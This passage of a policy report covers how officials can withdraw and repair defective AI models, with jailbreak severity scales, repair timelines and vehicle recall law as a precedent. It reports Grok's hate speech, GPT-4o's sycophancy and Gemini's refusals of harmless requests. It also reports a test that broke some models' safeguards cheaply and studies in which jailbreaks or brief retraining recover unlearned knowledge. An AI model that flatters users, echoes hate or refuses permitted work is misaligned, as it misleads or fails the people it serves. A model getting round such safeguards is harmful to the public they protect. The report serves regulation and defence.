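The legal tool was part of the problem. Export law let the Commerce Department act within hours, because the department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. But the letter restricted access by nationality, which had nothing to do with the fault. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so the restriction led to a shutdown for everyone. The order did not provide for intermediate measures, such as blocking security tasks while leaving the rest of the model available.

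Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the result a "global kill switch". He thinks the legal basis was at least plausible, and that export law might cover particular dangerous outputs, which would have allowed a narrower order. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. He also warns that controls on the model's parameters could shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair, because many are not American. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

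Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, noting that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. The essay also doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives an answer but never sees the parameters or code. It also criticises the government for withdrawing a technology worldwide "through a secret letter issued without warning".

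Export law can be more flexible when officials ease a restriction than when they impose it. When the model eventually returned, the department could approve some organisations before others, though this did not help anyone who needed the model on 13 June.

### What users lose

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June. In its complaint, Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion's claim that every further day of the order disrupted its product and operations. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

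Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days, about as long as Meta's Galactica, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes Legion as still integrating Fable 5 into its products. Legion could also have gone back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. Even so, the case shows how quickly companies now commit to a new model, and officials can't assume that no one depends on a recent release. Legion employs developers in Canada, so part of its staff would have lost access even under a version of the order that Anthropic could have applied by nationality.

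A withdrawal in June 2027, when thousands of products might have relied on the model, would have done far more damage. If the dosage chatbot disappeared, some users would ask a pharmacist, but others would guess or turn to another chatbot that might be no better. Before withdrawing a model, an official should find out what its users are likely to do instead, since the withdrawal helps them only if the alternative is safer.

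When the concern is security, withdrawing a model can also weaken defences. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June were using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did, and criminals could carry on with other tools. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had recently used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine".

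### Grading a jailbreak

A shared measure of severity would have given the two sides something more definite to argue about. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

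- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. One that exposes a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
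- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The sum gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or that a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

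Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. If a jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

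By Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0, but by Sacks's account it would score high on capability gain. The scale cannot settle this disagreement, but it shows that giving the same task to other public models and comparing the results could. Anthropic had begun such a comparison by the evening of 12 June.

Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners just after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same. The first axis makes that defence decisive. The principle is reasonable, since removing one model achieves little if ten others provide the same help, but it also lowers the standard as weaker safeguards spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, late July 2026) reports a test of how much it would cost to break four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological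 and cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model. If an assessor counts anything the two weaker models will do once jailbroken as already available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same things scores zero. Regulators should therefore decide for themselves which models belong in the comparison.

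The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a separate proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also uses four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | CJS scale | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak releases? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
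| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it still work in long conversations and autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

The bigger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the assessing, through a permanent process that receives reports, reproduces each jailbreak and tries it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to ending public access, with broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users in between. A body that does not sell the model would therefore run the deciding test. The agencies may lack the staff and access for this, but they would need far less of both than for a full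 evaluation of a new model.

Work on a common scale continued in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities. Developers are thus still writing the standard that officials may use to judge them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three CJS axes.

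All of these scales assume an attacker. The dosage chatbot would score zero on capability gain because a wrong dose doesn't help an attacker, yet it endangers 600 people a day who are using it normally. For such defects, an official needs simpler measures, such as how badly one answer can hurt someone, how many people receive such answers and whether they could notice the mistake.

### When to withdraw first and argue later

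Withdrawing a model before a full hearing is justified if someone independent of both the provider and the person who reported the fault has reproduced it, if the likely harm is grave and hard to undo, and if no narrower measure can prevent most of that harm in time. Reproducing a fault need not take long. CNAS notes that within six hours of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request, and repeating a known technique should be quicker than discovering one. If people are already being hurt, records of the injuries or attacks can replace a laboratory test.

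The provider should have a few hours to propose a narrower measure and show that it works. If it refuses, or won't let anyone test the model, the official can reasonably assume the worse of the two accounts. This would give companies a reason to respond with a proposal instead of a denial. The chance to respond also protects them from an order based only on a rival's or an investor's word.

Under this rule, the dosage chatbot should stay in service if a filter can be running by the evening and an outside tester confirms that it catches nearly all the dangerous doses. If the filter fails that test, the chatbot should stop answering questions about medicines. The provider should shut the chatbot down only if it can't separate those questions from the rest. Fable 5 probably did not meet the rule for a shutdown on 12 June. Amazon had a demonstration, but no independent body had publicly confirmed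 that it gave attackers anything new, and apparently nobody had tried a wider block on security requests.

An official who withdraws a model on early evidence will sometimes be wrong, so the order should expire after 72 hours unless someone else reviews the evidence and renews it. Three days is enough to reproduce a jailbreak, run it on other models and hear from the provider's engineers. For Fable 5 the deadline would have fallen on the evening of Monday 15 June, the day the Commerce Department had arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff. The order should also state what the provider must show to return the model to service, which the Commerce letter did not do. At the review, the official should have to prove that the danger is real and that a narrower measure won't contain it. Without that proof, the model should return under the best interim measure available while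 the repair continues. If the reviewer renews the withdrawal, a weekly review should cover the same questions, because a new filter may be ready within days.

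## Estimating how long each kind of repair takes

When a provider asks for three months to repair a model, the official can test the claim by having the provider divide the time among four jobs: finding the cause, making the change, testing the repaired model and deploying it. Making the change often takes the least time. For example, a developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in minutes but then need days to find out whether the instructions caused the defect.

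Several developers have published accounts of their own repairs, which an official can compare with a new claim. These accounts are limited, and for unlearning and full retraining an official has to rely mostly on estimates.

### Changed instructions

The quickest repair is to edit the system prompt. This requires no training, and the edit applies to new conversations as soon as the provider's servers load it. OpenAI did this within hours of recognising that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

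Finding the instruction responsible can take much longer. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software around the model brought a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers then ran *ablations*, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. They traced the fault to three lines, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Grok had therefore copied the tone of whatever thread it joined, including threads full of hate speech. Late on 11 July, less than four days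 after noticing the problem, xAI announced that it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

It is less clear whether this fixed the model. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between political extremes with the system prompt. He said he had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. The foundation model is the trained model that the service runs on, and Musk expected a later version to do better. Both explanations can be true, since the old instructions may have triggered the outburst while the training data made it possible. In that case xAI removed the trigger in four days, but the tendency would remain until it trained another model. An official given two explanations like these should ask which one the company's repair estimate assumes.

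Adding instructions doesn't change a model's parameters, and the user's messages can outweigh those instructions. A model may follow a rule about doses in most conversations but stop following it in a long one, or when a user insists.

### Rollback

A rollback requires no new training, and the provider can skip most of the tests because the earlier version has already been in service. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o still took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. Some people therefore keep using a defective version for hours after the provider begins removing it.

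A rollback does not fix the process that produced the fault. When OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had restored the old version, it was still testing further fixes and revising how it used feedback from users. A rollback also brings back any faults that the newer version had corrected, which could include security problems.

Rolling back works only if the defect is recent. The provider of the dosage chatbot can check this in about a day by asking the previous version the same questions. If that version gives dangerous doses just as often, a rollback is pointless. The comparison is worth asking for early because it takes little effort and shows roughly when the defect entered the model, which narrows the search for the cause.

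### Output filters

A provider needs only hours to set up a crude filter that looks for certain words and numbers. On the evening of 8 July, the day it noticed Grok's replies, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). A classifier takes longer because the provider has to collect examples of harmful and harmless answers, have people label them, train the small model and decide how suspicious an answer must look before the filter blocks it. Anthropic put a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 into service less than three weeks after the withdrawal, and spent part of that time negotiating with the government.

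Much of the work on a good filter goes into reducing false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of the chatbot's dangerous dosage answers and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the sound ones. Each day it blocks 594 of the 600 dangerous answers, but also 1,994 sound ones, so more than three in four blocked answers are sound. Just to block no more sound answers than dangerous ones, the provider has to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.3 percent while still catching as many dangerous answers. That takes many more examples and pharmacists to label them. A provider that wants another two weeks for this has a plausible case if a cruder filter is already running.

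Even a careful classifier may miss a dangerous answer in a language of which it has seen few examples.

### Further training on corrected examples

To correct the model itself, a developer usually repeats the later stages of training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says it takes a model that has finished its initial, general training and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers, *reward signals* score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the dosage chatbot, pharmacists would write the ideal answers, and one reward signal would penalise wrong doses.

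The new version then has to pass automated tests of its abilities, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. These were planned releases, and the company worked on many changes at once, so the interval is weak evidence of how fast it could correct a single fault in an emergency. Still, a provider that ships an update every ten weeks for commercial reasons should be able to explain to an official why a safety correction needs six months.

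Nobody should cut the retesting, because a round of training can change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. An update of this kind made GPT-4o sycophantic. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have caused the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Training the chatbot heavily on doses could similarly make it refuse to discuss medicines at all.

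### Google's "few weeks"

One older case shows how far off a developer's first estimate can be. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back.

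On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have Gemini's image tool back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). On 28 August, 188 days after the pause, 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google had announced the tool's return. If "few weeks" meant four, the repair took more than six times as long as Hassabis had hoped, counting from his statement.

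Even then the return was partial. Google's *New in Gemini* describes image generation of people as an early-access feature for paying subscribers, starting in English, that excluded minors and photorealistic images of identifiable people. Google had also replaced the faulty model, Imagen 2, with a new one, Imagen 3, instead of correcting it.

Perhaps the repair was harder than Hassabis expected, since Google did build new test sets and have people try to provoke failures. Or perhaps the pause did the company so little harm that it preferred to wait for the next model. Google's announcements fit either explanation. In both cases, an official who had relied on Hassabis's first estimate would have been badly wrong, even though Google had already published the cause of the defect by the time he gave it. Knowing the cause evidently isn't enough to predict when a repair will be finished, and a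 provider may feel less urgency once it has switched the faulty feature off.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is a short round of training on a small amount of material, which makes it attractive when time is limited. Gradient ascent runs the usual training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Other techniques train the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when the unwanted topic comes up. The computing probably takes hours or days, although no major developer appears to have published a duration for a commercial model. It is much harder to show that the knowledge is gone, and most recent experiments suggest that it usually remains in the model.

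Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six standard unlearning methods on a small open model, Yi-6B. They tried to make the model forget program code and abstracts of scientific papers, on which its accuracy was 78.9 percent. One version of gradient ascent, at its strongest setting, reduced this to 66.2 percent. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on the same material, and accuracy returned to about 77 percent.

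An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this training did more than teach the model the material a second time. The researchers trained one very small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster, so traces of its Korean must have survived. A blank model that had learned to imitate the English-only one had no such advantage. An acceptance test that looks only at a model's answers could not have told these models apart before the Korean training.

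Jailbreaks can also recover hidden knowledge without any retraining. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on two open models, using questions about knowledge that could help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Llama-3-8B, one of the models, answered 69 percent of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. The simNPO method reduced this to 26 percent, about what guessing would achieve with four options. With the most successful of several jailbreaks, the model simNPO had altered scored 60 percent.

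RMU held up far better, at 25 percent on direct questions and 28 percent under attack, but it also removed harmless knowledge. On 100 safe questions about closely related biology, the model's score fell from 100 to 26 percent. The second model, Zephyr-7B, fell from 98 to 47 percent. An AI model wrote these questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set, so the exact biology figures need some caution. But a few bad questions would not explain a drop of that size.

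Knowledge unlearned in one language can also remain accessible in another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented authors, had them unlearn some of those facts, and asked about them in five languages. One model that had learned the facts in Russian scored 95 when asked in Russian, and still scored 85 after unlearning in English. With facts learned in Turkish, the score fell from 99 to 44. The researchers also found that a single adjustment to the models' internal signals, without retraining, recovered 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90 percent in the other. Only someone with access to a model's internals could make this adjustment. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found similar differences between languages and scripts, and argue that information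 remains accessible if even one such method can recover it. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most gradient-based methods only suppress knowledge, and true forgetting is still an unsolved problem.

Most of these experiments used small open models. A large company may get better results with its own methods, but it should have to provide evidence that it has done so.

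Lee and colleagues did find a way to make unlearning last. They first suppress the unwanted ability, then damage the whole model with random noise, and finally train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model. The damage follows a simple formula:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × noise

β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the original parameters is lost, from none at 0 to all at 1. More damage removes the ability more reliably but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. In a more realistic test on a somewhat larger model, it lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88 percent. Lasting unlearning is therefore not much faster than retraining, and a provider that promises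 it within a week is probably only suppressing the ability.

Suppression is enough for some defects. People who ask the chatbot about a dose are not trying to extract a dangerous answer, so a correction that only hides the wrong doses could protect them if it works in every language the service offers. Damage to related knowledge would matter more here, because the 199,400 sound answers concern the same medicines as the 600 dangerous ones. For weapons knowledge and private data, suppression can only be an interim measure, because somebody will try to extract them.

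### Full retraining

The computing time for a full training run is simple to estimate. An official needs the number of calculations in the run, the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that the chips reach in practice:

time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip is capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds. Leading developers now train at this scale fairly often. The research group Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10²⁶ operations to February 2025 and expects around 30 by the start of 2027. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

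The result depends heavily on utilisation and the number of chips, both of which a provider can dispute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the Chinese companies they studied reached only 15 to 35 percent utilisation in the main stage of training. At those rates, the same run takes 33 to 77 days. With 20,000 chips at the original 40 percent, it takes 145 days. The provider chooses how many chips to use for the run, so an official should ask how many it owns or rents and what the rest are being used for. If they are training the company's next model, the official can treat the delay as a commercial choice when weighing it.

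The run in this example uses about 69 million chip-hours. It costs between $132 million and $153 million at the rental prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, which were $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. The cost of training a leading model is rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026.

The years and billions of dollars that a provider spent on the original model are a misleading guide to what a repair will take, because most of the money went on experiments that the repair need not repeat. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about 10 percent paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were about 12 and 23 percent. A developer that reuses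 its training recipe on cleaned data mainly has to pay for the final run again.

Training time also has a rough upper limit. Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A provider that plans more than nine months of computing for a repair should have to explain why.

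The provider has to find the bad data before the computing starts. If an outdated table of doses has spread to hundreds of websites, the new model will learn the same mistake from any copies the provider misses. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering at this scale impractical. As a rough estimate, cleaning the data takes two to six weeks, the computing four to eleven, the later training four to eight and the safety tests two to four. The total is 12 to 29 weeks, or about three to seven months. The provider can save some of that time by having pharmacists write the tests during the computing. The new model may also have faults that the old one lacked.

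### How far a repair reaches

When a provider repairs a hosted model, it updates the model on its own servers, so users don't have to install anything. But many providers let business customers stay on one version so that their products don't change unexpectedly. The provider's own chatbot may then be repaired while a pharmacy's app still runs the defective version. The provider knows who these customers are, so it can list the versions still in service and say when it will switch each one off.

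Copies of a model on phones, cars or medical devices change only when the device installs an update. Some devices are rarely online, and some owners put updates off. A repair may be ready in three weeks but take months to reach most devices, so a provider's estimate should give both figures.

Models built on the defective one are harder to reach. Another company may have trained the original further, and its version probably inherited the wrong doses. A company can also train a model on another model's answers without having that model's parameters. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A model trained on the dosage chatbot's answers would learn the dangerous ones too, and repairing the chatbot afterwards would not correct the newer model. The original provider can warn the companies it knows about,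 but each of them needs time to make its own repair.

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, whatever the deadline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, have tripled since 2023. A deadline can still require the publisher to take down the defective files, ask Hugging Face and similar websites to remove other copies, and release a corrected version, all of which it can do within days.

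Open weights also make most quick repairs ineffective, because whoever runs the model can leave out the filter and write a new system prompt. Ordinary unlearning is little better, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model, and Lee and colleagues found that a few steps of training can undo it. For a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, only the slow repairs are likely to last, and they protect only the people who switch to the new version.

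The durations marked as documented in the table come from developers' own accounts. The estimates assume a large developer that controls its own model.

| Repair | Typical time | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours (documented, GPT-4o); under four days with the search for the cause (documented, Grok) | Staff time | The model is unchanged and may ignore the instructions |
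| Rollback | About 24 hours (documented, GPT-4o) | Loss of the newer version's improvements | Old faults return; useless if the earlier version has the same defect |
| Output filter | Under a day for a first block (documented, Grok); under three weeks for a classifier (documented, Claude Fable 5) | Sound answers blocked | Reworded questions get through |
| Further training | Four to ten weeks (estimated); 188 days for a return with a new model (documented, Gemini images) | Expert examples and repeated tests | New faults elsewhere; the old behaviour may resurface |
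| Ordinary unlearning | Days to run, weeks to test (estimated) | Damage to related knowledge | Jailbreaks, other languages or brief retraining can bring the knowledge back |
| Unlearning with noise and imitation | 17 to 23 days of computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations (estimated from very small models), plus tests | 60 to 80 percent of the computing for full retraining | Unproven on large commercial models |
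| Full retraining | 29 days of computing in the example; three to seven months in all (estimated) | $132 million to $153 million for computing in the example (estimated) | Missed data can restore the defect; the new model may have other faults |

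## What recall law treats as a reasonable time

Retraining a model may take three to seven months, and officials need a standard for deciding whether that is too long. The most developed standard comes from American vehicle recall law. Congress passed the basic statute in 1966 and added a duty to repair defective vehicles in 1974. The law requires repair within a "reasonable time", but the only number it attaches to that phrase is for how long a car stays in the workshop. The other fixed deadlines apply earlier, to reporting the defect and warning people about it.

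### Report, warning, repair

The manufacturer first has to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the report is due within five working days after the manufacturer or the agency determines that the defect affects safety. The first report can leave out some details that the manufacturer does not have yet. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971) is a reply to International Harvester, a truck maker that wanted 15 days, but the limit has stayed at five. A carmaker can still gain time by being slow to decide that it has a safety defect, because the five days start with that decision.

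Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), a manufacturer must alert dealers electronically within three business days of its report to NHTSA if the defect is an immediate and substantial threat. It must write to owners within 60 days of the report, even if no repair exists yet, and write again once one does. The first letter explains the risk, any precautions the owner can take and the earliest date for a free repair. NHTSA can order an earlier mailing, and the factors it may consider would also suit AI models. They include how severe and how likely the harm is, whether owners can reduce it, and how long they will have to wait for the repair.

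Title 49 of the U.S. Code governs the repair itself. The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price. If it chooses repair and does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation. Failure to repair a vehicle within 60 days is *prima facie* evidence of an unreasonable delay, so the manufacturer has to rebut it. The government can extend the 60-day period for good cause if it publishes the reason before the period ends.

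Those 60 days begin when the owner brings the car in, and a visit before the repair date in the manufacturer's letter doesn't count, so the 60 days don't limit how long engineers spend designing the repair. The manufacturer proposes the repair date. According to the U.S. Code, it must be the earliest date on which parts and facilities "reasonably can be expected" to be available, and the government may disapprove it. An AI provider that cites recall law to justify a standard 60-day repair period has therefore misread the law.

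If the dosage chatbot's provider used all the time the vehicle timetable allows, it would report the defect after a week and warn its users 60 days later. By then, they would have received 40,200 dangerous answers. Carmakers get 60 days because they have to identify each car's owner and mail them a letter. The chatbot's provider can show a warning on the screen the same day, so it doesn't need 60 days.

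### Rental companies have one day

The statute is much stricter with companies that still hold the vehicles. A dealer may not hand over a new car under recall until it has been repaired. A rental company must stop renting out affected cars as soon as practicable, and no later than 24 hours after it receives the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. If no repair is available but the notice describes a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk, the company may make that alteration and keep renting out the car. Once the permanent repair becomes available, the car must have it before the company rents it out again.

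Private owners may keep driving a recalled car without having it repaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) notes that the agency has no power to force them to get the repair, and that the ban on selling unrepaired cars does not cover used ones.

A hosted chatbot is like a rental fleet because the provider keeps the model, lets people use it and can stop them with one instruction. This makes the rental rule the best precedent in recall law for a hosted model. It would give the provider a day to install an interim measure or stop the service, and would require the permanent repair as soon as it exists. But the rule requires the interim measure to *eliminate* the risk, which most output filters would not do. An official who borrows the rule would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The rule would not help with downloaded copies of an open-weight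 model, which are more like privately owned cars.

### Making a manufacturer go faster

If a repair programme is unlikely to finish within a reasonable time, the government can order the manufacturer to speed it up. It must find that the delay creates a risk of serious injury or death, and that the manufacturer could reasonably go faster by finding more sources of parts, using more repair shops, or both.

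An AI regulator would need a different list, because fixing a model takes no parts or workshops. The list could include more chips for the training run, more pharmacists to write test questions and an outside laboratory to share the testing. But the same reasoning applies. The official only has to identify a resource that would shorten the work, which is far easier than proving that the manufacturer's estimate is dishonest.

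NHTSA first used this power in November 2015, as Carrier Management (2015) reported, for the recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata.

### Takata's twelve groups

An inflator is the device that fills an airbag in a crash. Takata's inflators contained a propellant that deteriorated over the years with moisture and changing temperatures. The inflator could then explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. At the time of the first order, NHTSA counted about 23 million recalled inflators in 19 million vehicles from 12 manufacturers, and Takata could not make replacements fast enough.

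The agency therefore decided who should get the parts first by ranking vehicles on the inflator's age, how long the car had been in a hot, humid climate, and whether the inflator was on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both. An NHTSA official said the ranking was based on "who has the most chance of getting hurt or killed".

By December 2016 the recalls covered about 61 million inflators and 19 manufacturers. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) divided the vehicles into 12 groups and gave each a date by which the manufacturer needed enough parts to begin repairs. In 2015 NHTSA had already set a common completion date for the first three groups. For each later group, manufacturers had ten quarters from its launch to complete repairs, with targets of 15 percent after the first quarter, 40 after the second, 60 after the fourth, 90 after the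 eighth and 100 after the tenth.

| Group | Vehicles | Parts ready and repairs begin | All vehicles repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest risk, recalled in 2015 | 31 March 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 2 | Second-highest risk, recalled in 2015 | 30 September 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 3 | Third-highest risk, recalled in 2015 | 31 December 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 4 to 6 | Recalled in early 2016, in order of risk | March, June and September 2017 | September 2019 to March 2020 |
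| 7 and 8 | Due for recall in January 2017, riskiest climate first | December 2017 and March 2018 | June and September 2020 |
| 9 and 10 | Due for recall in January 2018 and January 2019 | June 2018 and March 2019 | December 2020 and September 2021 |
| 11 and 12 | Already fitted with a temporary part, riskiest climate first | March and September 2020 | September 2022 and March 2023 |

The temporary parts in the last two groups were new inflators of the same defective design. They were safe at first because the propellant takes years to deteriorate, but they would eventually become dangerous too. NHTSA accepted them as an interim measure and set a date for replacing them. An output filter also needs a replacement date, because it becomes less effective as attackers and ordinary users find new wordings that get past it.

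The 2016 order also closed gaps in the first one. Some manufacturers had been unsure how many parts counted as a "sufficient supply", so each now had to state its criteria and its stock under oath. A manufacturer that expected to miss a launch date had to apply for an extension, under oath, at least 45 days ahead. It had to explain the shortage, describe how it was developing and testing the new part, estimate how many parts it would have in time, and propose a new date. The order forbade manufacturers from delaying a launch to postpone their completion targets.

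General Motors told NHTSA in May 2016 that it was having trouble validating a substitute part and might miss the dates for groups 2 and 3. The agency granted it more time on 29 September, the day before the group 2 deadline. The delay arose because a manufacturer still had to prove that a different inflator was safe in its own cars, even though scientists had largely worked out why the original inflators exploded. According to the 2016 order, developing and validating a new part could add several months or more.

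### How many cars the deadlines reached

In November 2017, about six weeks before the first completion date, Krisher reported for the Associated Press that manufacturers had replaced 43 percent of all recalled inflators. They were about halfway to their goal for the most dangerous ones. According to Automotive Fleet, nearly 19.5 million inflators were due for replacement by the end of 2017, and about 6.2 million of them, almost a third, were still unaccounted for the following June. NHTSA had by then granted numerous extensions, partly because of a lack of parts, according to ISHN's *Advocates slam federal highway safety officials, automakers over delays in airbag recalls*.

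In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020), the independent monitor NHTSA put in place to oversee the recalls, reported completion rates of over 80 percent for groups 1 to 3 and 79 percent for groups 1 to 10. Up to a fifth of the highest-risk group of recalls therefore remained open three years after the date for full completion. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) counted 17 million inflators still to be repaired or accounted for, 18 deaths in the United States and more than 400 reported injuries. In February 2026, FCA told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired cars to stop driving them (CollisionWeek, *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles*, 2026).

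These figures fall short of the deadlines but are better than those for other recalls. NHTSA's 2026 report gives an average completion rate of 65.8 percent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, and Buretta found that recalls of older cars typically stall at around 60 percent. He attributes the difference to frequent messages through many channels and better data on owners. He had recommended those methods as monitor, but his comparison with recalls of cars of similar age supports his explanation.

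Once parts were available, the hard part was reaching owners and persuading them to get the repair. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of unrepaired cars change owner or address in a year. Many owners who got the letter found the repair inconvenient or did not understand that the airbag could kill them. Australia refused to register unrepaired cars and reached a 99.9 percent completion rate, according to the same NHTSA report. Switching off the defective version of a hosted model would put similar pressure on business customers that still use it.

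### Ranking the uses of a model

NHTSA could rank cars because they differed in age, place of registration and number of suspect inflators. All users of a hosted model share the same defective version, so an official would have to rank its uses instead.

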